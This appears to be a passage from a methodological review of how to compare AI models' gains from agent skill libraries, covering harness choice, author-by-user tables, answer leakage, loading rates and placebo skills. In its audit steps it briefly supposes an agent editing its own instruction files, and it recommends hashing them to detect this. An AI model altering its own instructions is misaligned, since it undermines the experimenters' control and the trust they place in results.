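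A crossed design runs every model in every harness. SkillBuffBench (Dong and colleagues, November 2026) is the fullest such design for skills. It runs eleven models in four harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Ginkley). Each pairing runs with no skills, with curated skills, and with a whole library that the agent must choose from, each with memory off and with memory on. With three repeats of each of four tasks, this comes to 288 runs per model and 3,168 in total.

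The task determines which tools the agent has, so every harness must offer the same set, and the experimenters switch off any tool that only one harness provides. This makes the comparison fairer but removes some of what people get from using a particular harness. The sandbox blocks the internet except for the model's own service and any outside database that the task needs. If the agent tries to reach a blocked source, the result of that run doesn't count.

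The main results will come from the runs with memory off, which follow five isolation rules:

- Each run gets a new temporary workspace.
- No run resumes or continues another session.
- Runs share no history, cache or memory folders.
- The harness's general memory is off or, if it has no off switch, starts empty.
- Afterwards, the experimenters keep only output files, logs and measurements, and nothing from the run enters the context of a later one.

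The first version has two tasks in materials science and two in biology, and no results. No later version had appeared by early December 2026. Even with results, four tasks would be a narrow basis for a general conclusion. The choice of models is a more basic limitation for comparing weak and strong ones. Dong and colleagues take the two most capable models from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the most capable open model from each of five Chinese companies, so the pool has no deliberately weak models and no long series of models running from weak to strong. Outsiders also can't fully repeat the experiment, because the text of several skills is private. One of the four harnesses, Ginkley, comes from the company where the corresponding author works.

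### One common harness or each model's best

Few experimenters can run a full crossed design, so most must either run all the models in one harness or give each model the harness that suits it best. Vals AI, a company that tests models, runs every model on SkillsBench in the same harness, with and without skills. SkillsBench used OpenHands for 15 of its 18 model-harness pairings.

With a common harness, only the model changes, but the harness may suit some models better than others. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, tested ten models in seven harnesses and found that higher-scoring models varied less between harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 66.5 and 73.1 on general tasks in every harness, while Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. An unsuitable common harness is therefore more likely to handicap the weak model, whose small gain from skills could then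 be mistaken for an inability to use them. Codex probably handicapped Qwen3.5-27B in this way. The model completed only 2.3% of the tasks without skills, so it may have been struggling to operate the harness at all.

Giving each model its best harness reduces this handicap and is closer to what a careful buyer would do. But "best" could mean the highest score with skills or the largest gain from them. For GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-27B in the study by Cheng and colleagues, the difference of gains is 0.8 points by the first definition and 5.7 by the second. The harness built by a model's maker isn't reliably its best one either. In the tests by Li, Zhou and colleagues, Opus 5 scored highest with Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, but GPT-6 Astra never scored highest with Codex.

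Matching harnesses to models also seems to help only a little in most cases. Yao and colleagues chose a harness for each model on one set of tasks and tested the choice on others, so that lucky results in the first set would not inflate the measured benefit. Compared with using one shared harness, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points and hardly changed the average score.

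Comparing each model in its best harness is more useful for a buyer choosing between complete agents. A common harness is better for finding out whether know-how is in the skills or the model, provided that every model can operate it. A few practice tasks without skills would show whether they can. Repeating the experiment in a second common harness is worthwhile. GPT-5.5 gained 3 to 8 points more than Qwen3.5-27B in all three of Cheng and colleagues' harnesses, so the direction of that result doesn't depend on which of the three is used, but its size does.

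## Choosing skills that do not favour one model

Even when every model receives the same skill files and runs under the same conditions, the way the files are written may help some models more than others. Authors often test a skill on one model and stop editing once that model succeeds. If that model checks its work without prompting, the author has no reason to write "check the result" into the skill, and a model without that habit lacks an instruction it needs. The experiment then partly measures how well each model supplies missing steps.

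### Finding the missing steps

Lan and colleagues, whose rewritten spreadsheet skill improved GPT-4.1-mini's results so much, built their study around this explanation. They used three sets of tasks. SpreadsheetBench has requests from online forums to edit real workbooks. OfficeQA has questions that require finding the right table in old US Treasury bulletins and calculating a number. DABench has data-analysis questions about tables. They tested on 200 tasks from SpreadsheetBench, 70 from OfficeQA and 150 from DABench. For each set, they kept 20 other tasks for rewriting the skill and 30 for choosing the best version. The spreadsheet skill came from Anthropic, and the others came from public collections.

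The rewriting starts with the strong model solving the practice tasks with the original skill. The weak model attempts the same tasks, and a separate instance of the strong model turns both records into lists of steps. Each step gets one of six general roles, such as "execute" or "validate", and a more specific label. A program then matches steps between the two lists, keeping them in order, so that the total penalty is as low as possible. The penalty for a pair of steps is 0 if both the role and the specific label match, 0.5 if only the role matches, 0.75 if only the specific label matches and 1 if neither does. A step without a partner also adds 1.

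distance = lowest total cost ÷ (strong model's steps + weak model's steps)

In a worked example, both runs have five steps and the lowest cost is 4, so the distance is 4/10 = 0.40. This is large because two runs of equal length can't score above 0.5, although the scale nominally goes up to 1. Pairing each step with its counterpart adds at most 1 to the cost.

The distance doesn't identify the missing step, so another instance of the strong model, the diagnoser, compares the runs and looks for steps that the weak model omits, does badly or does in the wrong order. On the spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4 typically reopened the saved workbook and printed the values in the rows it had changed. GPT-4.1-mini often stopped as soon as a script reported that the formulas had recalculated without errors. A first revision of the skill got GPT-4.1-mini to recalculate routinely, but it still didn't check its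 results properly. In one task it read back row 4 when the answer belonged in row 3, and in another it ran a check that printed nothing and then reported success. The diagnoser therefore proposed a mandatory check of the cells named in the request, the first and last edited rows, a row in between, and one cell that should not have changed.

These are the weak models' pass rates with no skill, with the original and with the version rewritten for that model:

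| Tasks | Weak model | No skill | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-4.1-mini | 15.5 | 25.5 | 48.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.4 mini | 48.0 | 39.5 | 51.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench | Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0 | 15.5 | 26.0 |
| OfficeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 17.1 | 8.6 | 18.6 |
| OfficeQA | GPT-5.4 mini | 21.4 | 14.3 | 30.0 |
| DABench | GPT-4.1-mini | 74.7 | 68.7 | 80.7 |
| DABench | GPT-5.4 mini | 77.3 | 81.3 | 86.0 |
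| DABench | Qwen3.5-2B | 19.3 | 7.3 | 22.0 |

With the rewritten skill, all eight rows scored above the baseline, including the six in which the original had lowered the score. Some of the final gains are tiny (GPT-4.1-mini's 1.5 points on OfficeQA amount to a single task), but the change of sign matters because somebody who had tested only the original files could have concluded that those models couldn't use a skill that helped a strong model. A weak model's small or negative gain isn't good evidence about the model until somebody has tried to complete the skill's text.

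Rewriting a skill for a weaker model can change the comparison between models, but it doesn't always. On SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.4 scored 76.5% with the version rewritten for GPT-4.1-mini, which raised its gain from 8.5 to 17.5 points. GPT-4.1-mini's gain rose from 10 to 33 points, so GPT-5.4's gain minus GPT-4.1-mini's went from −1.5 to −15.5. With GPT-5.4 mini as the weak model, the rewriting barely changed the difference, but that result depends on GPT-5.4's reported score of 81.3% with the text rewritten for GPT-5.4 mini. A single run of 200 tasks can score only in steps of half a point, so the 81.3% must come from several runs or a different number of tasks.

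### Whose know-how the missing steps are

One can reply that the original result correctly showed the know-how was in the model, because the strong model supplied the missing steps itself.

This is a fair account of the original result, but it doesn't show that the steps have to come from the model, since GPT-4.1-mini could follow many of them once they were in the text. GPT-5.4 also scored at least 9 points higher with the rewritten spreadsheet skills than with the original, so it can't have been reliably supplying all the added help by itself. Lan and colleagues suggest that it performed some steps inconsistently and that writing them down made it more consistent.

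EvoSkill, a rival method, edits a skill using only the weak model's failures. On SpreadsheetBench, it raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 39.5% with the original skill to 50.0%, close to the 51.5% the model reached with the strong model's runs. GPT-4.1-mini scored 36.5% with EvoSkill and 48.5% with the strong model's runs. The strong model's example therefore helped GPT-4.1-mini much more than GPT-5.4 mini.

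Some of the repairs changed an existing rule instead of adding a missing step. Anthropic's spreadsheet skill always required formulas and prohibited fixed values calculated in Python, but one of the forum requests asked for fixed sums. The version rewritten for GPT-5.4 mini keeps formulas as the default but allows fixed values when the user asks for them. An agent that follows the original rule literally fails such a task, and this is a fault in the skill more than a lack of competence in the model.

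The most defensible conclusion from an unrepaired skill is therefore a narrow one, that the strong model supplied what this text left out. Whether a weak model could have used a better text is a separate question, which the experimenter has to test. (It also matters for risk, because somebody can rewrite a skill after a developer has finished testing the agent.)

### Why adding detail is not a neutral repair

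If weak models lack steps, the obvious remedy is to spell everything out. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, tested whether this works. They took one library for ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and prepared concise, moderate and detailed versions. The concise advice on finding an object is to search every surface and container once before going back to any. The detailed version turns this into six numbered steps with sample commands and an example. The table gives each model's success rate without skills and its gain from each version, computed from the reported success rates:

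| Model | No skills | Concise | Moderate | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% | −0.7 | +2.9 | −4.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1% | −4.2 | −7.1 | −15.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9% | −1.1 | +4.2 | +9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4% | +4.3 | +5.0 | +6.5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 10.7% | +1.4 | −2.1 | −10.7 |
| Gemma3-12B | 7.9% | +7.8 | +1.4 | +7.1 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21.4% | +15.0 | +13.6 | +22.9 |

The detailed version helped the larger models most and made several small ones perform much worse. Gemma3-4B completed no tasks with it. The gains of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B differed by 3.1 points with the concise library and by 24.6 points with the detailed one, even though the models and tasks were the same and the underlying advice was nearly the same.

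The detailed version adds content as well as words, so it is only nearly the same as the shorter one. For example, its instructions for heating food include warnings about common mistakes and extra steps for taking the food out again. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of these additions, but it shows that a longer skill isn't automatically fairer.

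This seems to contradict the results of Lan and colleagues, whose rewritten spreadsheet skill was full of extra instructions. The results probably differ because Lan and colleagues added instructions in response to failures they had observed in a particular weak model, and kept the version that scored best on separate tasks, while Yu and colleagues made every entry longer, whether or not a model needed it. Yu and colleagues concluded from the records of the runs that Qwen3-8B often took short, effective routes without the skills, and that the skills made it explore and deliberate too much.

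Yu and colleagues then had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, search for a good library for each Qwen model separately. Compared with using no skills, these libraries raised scores by 14.3, 25.8, 26.4 and 29.3 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Qwen3-8B, which had lost points with all three shared versions, rose from 32.1% without skills to 57.9%. Its earlier loss, again, came from the text rather than a fixed limit of the model.

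These tailored libraries can't replace a common one in the experiment, because they contain different advice. On a simulated shopping site, the 4B model tended to guess at similar colours, so its skill was to leave a product's page if the exact colour was missing. The 8B model gave up on products too easily, so its skill was to buy the closest colour anyway and collect partial credit. A single library with either rule would favour the model whose habit it corrects.

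### The author-by-user table

The best way to see whether a library favours one model is to have several models each write a library, then test every library on every model. The results form a table with a row for each model that wrote a library, a column for each model that used one, and the gain from using it in each cell. The experiment needs the comparison across a row, where different models use the same library. A column shows how much one model's gain depends on which model wrote the library.

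*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful table of this kind. Its system lets an agent practise on training tasks, collects lessons from the attempts in a set of notes, and proposes one change to the skills at a time. It keeps a change only if the agent's score on separate validation tasks improves. The researchers repeated the whole process three times and averaged the results. They put the full text of the skills into the system prompt, so no model could miss a skill by failing to open its file.

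On spreadsheet tasks, the gains in percentage points were:

| Skills developed with | Used by Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +6.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 | −11.2 | −32.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +18.4 | +26.2 | +40.9 | +23.7 | +12.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +8.4 | +24.5 | +35.2 | +20.5 | +26.1 |

The library from the small Qwen model helped that model the most, but Gemini, the strongest baseline performer, fell from 50.5% to 18.1% with it. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to workarounds written into the skills. The small model had learned to avoid errors by writing single-line Python commands and following fixed rules for converting text, but these instructions kept Gemini from writing a complete program. The skills also split checking into many small operations, and Gemini sometimes ran out of steps before finishing. A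 skill developed on a weak model can therefore make a strong one perform worse, and a skill from a strong model can fail to help a weak one.

Gemini and Qwen3.6-27B each did better with its own library than with the other's, but Qwen3.5-4B gained nearly three times as much from Qwen3.6-27B's library as from its own. A model has an advantage with its own library only if it writes reasonably good skills.

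The table also gives a way to check whether a conclusion depends on who wrote the skills. Subtracting the 4B model's gain from the 27B model's gain, with the same library in both cases, produces these differences of gains across all five kinds of task:

| Skills developed with | Spreadsheets | Treasury documents | Web search | Household tasks | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | −6.7 | +12.5 | +7.2 | −10.0 | +8.1 |
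| Qwen3.6-27B | +22.5 | +16.4 | +7.8 | −7.8 | −2.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +26.8 | +8.4 | +18.7 | – | −2.3 |

(The dash is there because Gemini solved every household validation task without help, so the system never developed a library with it.)

On Treasury documents and web search, the larger model gained more from skills regardless of who wrote them. On household tasks, the smaller model gained more with both available libraries. Because these results held across libraries, they are much more credible than a result from one library. On spreadsheets, which model gained more depended on who wrote the skills, so the claim that "skills help the stronger model more" is incomplete unless it names the library. The same was true in mathematics, but two of the three differences there are small enough that chance could easily explain them.

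In *SKILLGEN*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested skills from six models on the same six models across four sets of tasks, making 120 comparisons when cases of a model using its own skill are excluded. The gain was zero or positive in 70% of comparisons, including 42% where it exceeded 5 points, and negative in the other 30%. The 70% figure makes the results look better than they were, because they discarded skills that failed an earlier test and counted them as a gain of exactly zero.

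In that study, a skill's "author" is the source model, which only supplied successful and failed attempts. GPT-5.4 mini analysed them and wrote every skill. This holds writing ability constant, so the rows differ mainly in which model's attempts the skill was based on. The best source on ALFWorld was Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, so a strong model is not always the best source. This may be because a model that fails in ordinary ways leaves a better record of what a skill needs to explain, but the study doesn't test this.

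The way Ma and colleagues select skills can bias a comparison between models, because it chooses wording for its fit to one of them. Their system tries up to eight versions and keeps the one that helps the source model most on a set of checking tasks. By the eighth round, the latest version lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while the best version so far raised it by 8.1. Some of the apparent benefit will be luck on the checking tasks. Picking the best version is still sensible for a user of the source model.

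A skill written by a person can still favour one model, because the writer has assumptions about what a reader needs to be told. *SKILLOPT* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) included human-written skills among the methods it compared on GPT models. On household tasks, the human-written skill raised GPT-5.5's score by 8.2 points but lowered GPT-5.4 mini's by 16.4 and GPT-5.4 nano's by 4.4. On questions about document images, nano gained 42.7 points and GPT-5.5 gained 11.3, though nano started from a much lower baseline.

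Yang and colleagues also report that a spreadsheet skill optimised on GPT-5.4 improved every smaller GPT model they tried, and that one developed in Codex gave a 59.7-point gain in Claude Code. Transferring skills from a large model to smaller ones fills only one row of the experiment's table, so detecting a bias toward the large model also requires a library developed on a small one.

### Libraries that models build for themselves

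Many studies let each model build its own library and then compare the gains. The models then use different libraries, so the comparison cannot separate the library's effect from the model's. The same problem affects skills that a model writes just before solving a task.

Tang and colleagues also ran this version of the experiment. Averaged over their five kinds of task, Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters gained 12.3, 17.5 and 23.9 points from the libraries they had developed themselves. The larger models may have used skills better, written better skills, or both, and these figures do not separate the two abilities.

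The author-by-user table shows how thoroughly they are mixed. On spreadsheets, the 27B model gained 40.9 points from its own library and the 4B model gained 6.5 from its own, a difference of 34.4. There are two ways to divide it, depending on which library one uses to compare the models:

- If both models use the 27B model's library, the difference in use is 40.9 − 18.4 = 22.5 points. The remaining 11.9 points are what the 4B model loses by having its own library instead.
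- If both use the 4B model's library, the difference in use is −0.2 − 6.5 = −6.7 points. The remaining 41.1 points are what the 27B model gains by having its own library instead.

The problem of joint causes also applies to writing and using skills. We can't tell from the 34.4-point difference how much comes from each ability, and even which model uses skills better depends on the library.

A self-built library can also be empty. Gemini scored 85.9% on household tasks both with and without "evolved" skills, because it never developed any. The zero gain therefore doesn't show that Gemini couldn't benefit from skills on those tasks. Comparisons of self-built libraries are still useful for finding which model makes the best self-improving agent, but they can't show whether the benefit comes from the skill text or from the model reading it.

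### Scripts that do the work by themselves

Following written instructions can take more ability than running a script. If a skill includes a script that completes the whole task, every model that can run a command will benefit, and the experiment will show equal gains for a trivial reason. The know-how is in the library in that case, but the result doesn't show whether a weak model can follow written know-how, which is usually what people want to learn.

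A simple test is to run each script without a model. A fixed program gives the script the files and values stated in the task, leaves every other option at its default, and sends the output to the normal grader. If the output passes, the script can do the task alone. If it passes only after a person chooses the settings, choosing them is part of what the experiment measures.

It's best to report results separately for tasks that scripts can complete alone. Suppose scripts can complete 20 of 100 tasks alone, and both models fail those 20 without the library. On the other 80 tasks, the weak model gains nothing from the skills and the strong model completes 16 more. Overall, the weak model gains 20 points, more than half the strong model's gain of 36, but none of the weak model's gain comes from skills it had to interpret.

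A script that does only part of a task leaves more to the model than its name might suggest. In one of Lan and colleagues' examples, GPT-4.1-mini ran the spreadsheet skill's recalculation script, which reported zero errors and zero formulas. The script had worked correctly, but with no formulas to recalculate, its report did not show whether the values were right. The model took the report as confirmation that the workbook was usable.

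Ma and colleagues tested skills with and without scripts and reference documents. In predicting whether a chemical reaction would give a good yield, the complete bundles did better than plain text, and skills raised accuracy by an average of 16.1 points across six models. The effect varied widely between models. Mistral-Nemo fell from 43.3% to 20.0% on 30 test questions because its skill corrected three wrong answers but made ten right ones wrong. It is better to test whether scripts make a library fairer, by running an extra arm without them, than to assume that they do.

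### Answers that leak into the skills

A skill can also help because it contains the answer to a test task. This can happen unintentionally when an author develops a skill by working through the same tasks later used to test it. Systems that develop skills automatically need particular care. In Tang and colleagues' system, the agent that proposes skills sees the correct answers to the training tasks, which is acceptable only because the test tasks are different.

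Leakage tends to make a weak model look good. In the extreme case, both models copy the answers and score 100%. If their baselines were 30% and 60%, they gain 70 and 40 points. The weak model gains more only because it had more wrong answers to replace.

Outright answers in a skill are easy to search for, but some content falls between an answer and a procedure. The spreadsheet skill that Lan and colleagues' system rewrote for GPT-5.4 mini includes a formula with particular cell ranges, a method for totalling category codes such as A2 and B1, and a long rule about averaging the latest few nonblank values. These details look like they came from individual practice workbooks. They would help most on requests that resemble the practice ones, though they don't reveal the answers to the 200 test tasks, which were separate.

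Some evidence suggests that the rewriting produced more than a set of special cases. Lan and colleagues tried the same skills on WikiTableQuestions, a different set of tasks in which the agent answers a question about a table and writes the result in a cell. GPT-4.1-mini scored 44.4% with the original spreadsheet skill and 69.2% with the rewritten one, while GPT-5.4 mini went from 75.6% to 77.6%. The comparison did not include a test without skills, so it shows that rewriting improved the skill text but not how much the agent gains from having a library.

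Another check is to change a test task's data so that the correct answer changes but the method does not. A skill that teaches the method should help as much as before. If the benefit disappears, or agents keep producing the old answer, the skill probably contained a solution to the original task.

### Freezing and auditing the library

The checks need to happen before anyone sees the final scores, because after that it is hard to repair a skill without favouring the result one hoped for. A workable order is:

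1. Record where every skill came from: who or what wrote it, which models' attempts the author saw, which tasks the author used, and which model's scores decided the final wording.
2. Set the test tasks aside. Nobody who edits the library should see them, and neither should any model that helps with the editing.
3. Collect at least two libraries for the same tasks, one developed with a strong model and one with a weak model. If there is money for a third, take it from a person or from a model outside the comparison.
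4. Run every model on practice tasks with each library and read the failures. Look for steps that only some models perform, rules that conflict with reasonable requests, and workarounds that a stronger model doesn't need.
5. Repair each library as one common text. Give every model the same number of rounds in which its failures can prompt changes, and reject a change that helps one model by harming another. Keep the unrepaired version too.
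6. Run the scripts without a model and mark the tasks they complete. Search the skills for names, numbers, formulas and distinctive phrases from the test tasks, and try some tasks with altered data.
7. Freeze each library by making its files read-only and recording a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file. Check the hash after every run, since an agent with access to the folder might edit its own instructions.
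8. Test every model with every frozen library, including the unrepaired versions, and publish the full author-by-user table. If somebody later finds a mistake in a skill, the corrected library is a new version and needs fresh test tasks.

This multiplies the number of runs. An experimenter who can't do all of them should keep both authors and drop some of the models between the weakest and the strongest, because testing more models with the same library can't fix a result that reverses when the author changes.

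## Separating what a model knows, finds and follows

Even with the library frozen, a small gain could mean that the model already knew the procedure, never opened the skill or couldn't follow it. Logs of which files each run opened can separate some of these cases, and a few extra experimental arms can separate more.

### The steps between a skill and a better score

Suppose a user asks for a PDF report full of chemical formulas, and the library contains Anthropic's PDF skill, with its warning that subscripts can print as black boxes. For the warning to help, the model has to:

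1. notice from the skill's short description that it applies to this job
2. load the skill by opening SKILL.md
3. understand that the warning covers the 2 in CO₂
4. follow the warning when it writes the code, perhaps many steps later

The warning also has to be news to the model. A model that already avoids the black boxes gains nothing from reading about them.

The log directly shows only whether the model opened the skill file. If it didn't, the model may have overlooked the skill or judged it unnecessary. If it did and the subscripts are still wrong, the model may have misunderstood the skill or failed to follow it. A tester can check by giving the model the skill's text and asking what the skill requires for this document. If the model answers correctly but then writes the wrong code, it understood the skill but didn't follow it.

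### Chance of loading times effect once loaded

Let p be the share of runs that load a skill, L the pass rate in those runs, U the pass rate in the other runs, and B the baseline. The gain then has two parts:

gain = p × (L − B) + (1 − p) × (U − B)

If runs that leave the skill unopened pass as often as the baseline (U = B), the second part disappears:

gain = p × (L − B)

The gain is the chance of loading a skill times the effect once loaded. Gemini 3.1 Pro in the OpenHands harness fits this formula well. By the counts Li and colleagues published for SkillsBench, it opened a skill in 54.0% of its runs and passed 68.7% of those. It passed about 34% of its other runs, close to its baseline of 33.8%. The formula predicts a gain of 0.540 × (68.7 − 33.8), or about 19 points, and the actual gain was 19.0.

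Grok 4.3 gained almost as much in the same harness, but for different reasons. The third row below is the gain divided by the first two rows. This calculation assumes that the models opened skills equally often on easy and hard tasks, and that skills never made a model fail a task it would otherwise have solved.

| | Grok 4.3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that opened a skill | 84.7% | 54.0% |
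| Attempts failed without skills | 77.2% | 66.2% |
| Share of those failures repaired once a skill was open | 29% | 53% |
| Gain | 18.8 points | 19.0 points |

Grok and Gemini gained nearly the same amount, but for different reasons. Grok opened skills more often and had more failures to repair, while Gemini repaired nearly twice the share of its failures once it had the skill text. A reminder to open its skills might therefore help Gemini a lot. Grok already opens most of its skills, so it would need clearer instructions or more competence to improve.

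### When the formula fails

Loading rates in SkillsBench ran from 46.4% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 99.2% for GPT-5.5 in Codex. For several models, the runs that left the skills closed did not match the baseline. The fourth column below follows from the other published figures:

| Model in OpenHands | Opened a skill | Passed if opened | Passed if not | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 68.7% | about 34% | 33.8% |
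| MiniMax M3 | 68.6% | 54.6% | about 50% | 29.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 57.9% | 57.3% | about 50% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 46.4% | 29.8% | about 12% | 16.0% |

The formula predicts a gain of 17.1 points for MiniMax M3, but the model gained 23.3. The most likely explanation is that M3 didn't open skills on tasks it found easy. The runs that opened a skill would then be on harder tasks, so comparing them with the overall baseline would understate how much the skill helped.

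A better estimate for such cases divides the gain by the loading rate. If an unopened folder has no effect on a run, the whole gain comes from the runs that opened it, and the result is the average effect on those runs. For M3 this is 23.3 / 0.686, or about 34 points, compared with 24.9 from subtracting the baseline. The estimate doesn't require runs that opened the folder and runs that didn't to be equally difficult, but it fails if the skill descriptions alone give useful hints or distract the model.

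Comparing each loaded run with a baseline run on the same task can still misjudge the skill's effect. Suppose a skill is useless, the agent passes a task half the time, and it opens the skill only in runs that would have passed anyway. All the runs that opened the skill then pass, compared with half of the baseline runs. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review of skill evaluations, describes a case in which such selection alone creates an apparent benefit of 50 points.

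The main comparison should therefore include every run, whether or not it opened a skill. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) followed this rule, and recorded a skill as read only when the software running the agent had opened it. The loading rate also depends on whether a run must open one skill or all of them to count. SkillsBench counts a run as loaded if it opened any of the task's skills, but many tasks come with several. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 opened at least one curated skill in 62% of its runs and all of them in only 49%.

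Deciding which tasks a model "already knew" carries a similar risk. If a task counts as known when the model passes all three baseline runs, a model with a 70% chance of passing each run will meet that standard 34% of the time (0.7³), and its baseline score will then look like 100%. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) tested rules that withhold skills where a model seems not to need them. These rules appeared to beat always loading the skills by 2 to 3 points on SkillsBench data, but by 4.5 to 6.5 points on shuffled data in which skills had no real effect. None gave a significant improvement on held-out runs. The runs used to decide whether a model knew a task should therefore be separate from the runs used to measure its gain.

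### Loading habits

*Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) found that models did not get steadily better at deciding when to open a skill as their size increased. With the same skill collection and search system, some models loaded skills almost indiscriminately and others hardly ever did. Many also loaded skills at substantial rates when none of the top 50 search results was the right one.

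*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (November 2026) shows how large these differences can be. The model picks skills in response to a separate prompt, and the harness then adds the chosen text to the prompt for writing code. The open model gpt-oss-120b picked more than ten times as many skills as gpt-6-sol, and gpt-6-luna was in between, with 1.2 to 1.9 skills per prompt. The order was the same under all four ways of managing the library.

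gpt-oss-120b may have gained more from better library management (5.1% on average) because it used skills more heavily. However, gpt-6-luna picked at least twice as many skills as gpt-6-sol and gained slightly less (1.9% compared with 2.1%). The libraries also differed, because each agent started every task with an empty library and wrote its own skills. A model may have picked few skills because it had written few worth picking. The counts are good evidence that models differ in how much stored advice they use, but they don't show which model would use the same advice better.

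### Skill text placed directly in context

The simplest extra arm puts the skill's text into the model's context at the start, so the model doesn't have to select or load the skill. The difference in performance between this arm and the one where the model does both itself estimates how much is lost in those two steps.

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) does this by putting the harness's own skill-loading command at the start of the prompt. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) puts its whole skill set into the system prompt, which is easy because the skills are all behavioral rules that apply to every task. If a skill includes scripts or reference files, the model still has to open them itself, so direct placement removes only part of the loading step.

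This arm does not always give an upper bound on what the skills can do, because it puts the skill file's text in the model's context even when the task doesn't need it, and following an unnecessary procedure can use up steps.

### Choice from a large library

An arm with a large library adds the problem of finding the right skill among others. Liu and colleagues made this harder in stages, on the 84 SkillsBench tasks they used for forced loading. They first added distracting skills, which a search had found for the same task, to bring the total to five. They then made the models search about 34,000 skills, with the curated ones included and later with them removed. The gains, computed from the pass rates, were:

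| Setting | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must load all curated skills | +20.0 | +20.7 | −0.7 |
| Chooses what to load | +15.8 | +11.1 | +4.7 |
| Chooses, with distracting skills added | +8.1 | +13.2 | −5.1 |
| Searches a collection that includes the curated skills | +4.7 | +6.2 | −1.5 |
| Searches a collection without them | +3.0 | −0.8 | +3.8 |

The model with the larger gain changes from one setting to the next. Some of this may be chance, since each figure comes from three runs per task, but it is a strong reason to specify the setting rather than just call it "with skills". The distracting skills hurt Claude most. The share of its runs that opened every curated skill fell from 49% to 31%.

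Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, looked more closely at how similar skills crowd out the right one. They took SkillsBench tasks on which each supplied skill raised a model's pass rate by at least 4 points, and compared a library of only those skills with libraries of 52, 102 and 202. With 202 skills, Haiku 4.5's pass rate was 26 points lower and Sonnet 4.6's was 15 points lower. The two models failed in different ways:

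| Model and library | Opened only right skills | Opened at least one wrong skill | Opened none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, right skills only | 80.9% | – | 19.1% |
| Haiku 4.5, 202 skills | 29.3% | 4.8% | 65.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6, right skills only | 97.5% | – | 2.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6, 202 skills | 81.4% | 14.0% | 4.5% |

Haiku mostly stopped opening skills, while Sonnet kept opening them but chose the wrong ones more often. In one task, the agents had to count the coins in a video of a Mario game. The library contained a skill for extracting video frames, and its description seemed to fit the request better than those of the right skills. The agents opened it in all 26 runs.

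Song and Wei also split the fall in pass rate into the effects of worse selection and a longer context. They measured the first by changing how often each kind of run occurred while keeping the pass rate for each kind fixed, and the second by doing the reverse. Averaged over both models, worse selection accounted for 14 of the 21 points lost with 202 skills. The 7 points attributed to longer context could be noise, because the 95% interval runs from −13 to 25.

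Their conclusion that selection is the main bottleneck rests mostly on the results for Haiku, where selection accounted for 17 of 26 points. For Sonnet, it accounted for only 4 of 15. The method also assumes that a run's pass rate reflects the choice of skill, but task difficulty affects it too. With 202 skills, Sonnet passed 80% of the few runs in which it opened no skills and 51% of those in which it opened only the right ones, probably because it left the skills closed on tasks it could already do.

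Both the number of skills in the library and the choice of skills matter. *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026) found that when the harness showed every skill at once, Qwen3-8B got worse at picking the right one as the library grew. The larger Qwen3-14B coped with easy and medium distractors, but hard ones misled it. A library full of obviously irrelevant skills could therefore make the stronger model look better at using skills than a library of near-duplicates would.

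Giving the baseline arm a library too helps isolate the effect of the skill being tested. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) puts the same decoy skills in both arms and adds the tested skill to only one. Without the decoys, the measured gain would also include any effect of having skills to look through.

### Placebo skills and the one skill needed

Adding a skill also lengthens the context, which can worsen a model's performance whatever the skill contains. The effect of the content is the score with real skills minus the score with placebo skills, which are irrelevant skills of matching length. SkillsBench has no placebo condition, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation.

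In July 2026, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (*SkillCenter*) tested four models on a pool of about 2,000 programming and data-processing tasks, each with a hidden reference answer and a pass-or-fail check. Their library holds 216,938 skills, about half of them written by an automated system from journal articles and technical sources. They ran each model under three conditions: with no skills, with the three skills whose titles best matched the task's keywords, and with three fixed irrelevant skills of similar length. All the skill text went directly into the prompt.

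Another arm supplied the single skill that the task needed, which removes the search problem entirely. Sha and colleagues used it on two separate sets of tasks. One consisted of 260 small tasks governed by invented conventions, such as an unusual checksum or number encoding, with the rules written only in the skill. The other had 18 tasks that asked for details from particular research papers, such as the dose of a reagent. These are the pass rates:

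| Model | Ordinary tasks, no skills | With searched skills | With placebos | Invented conventions, needed skill | Research details, needed skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 96% | 96% | 98% | 67% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 83% | 84% | 72% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 93% | 91% | 91% | 100% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 92% | 93% | 99% | 61% |
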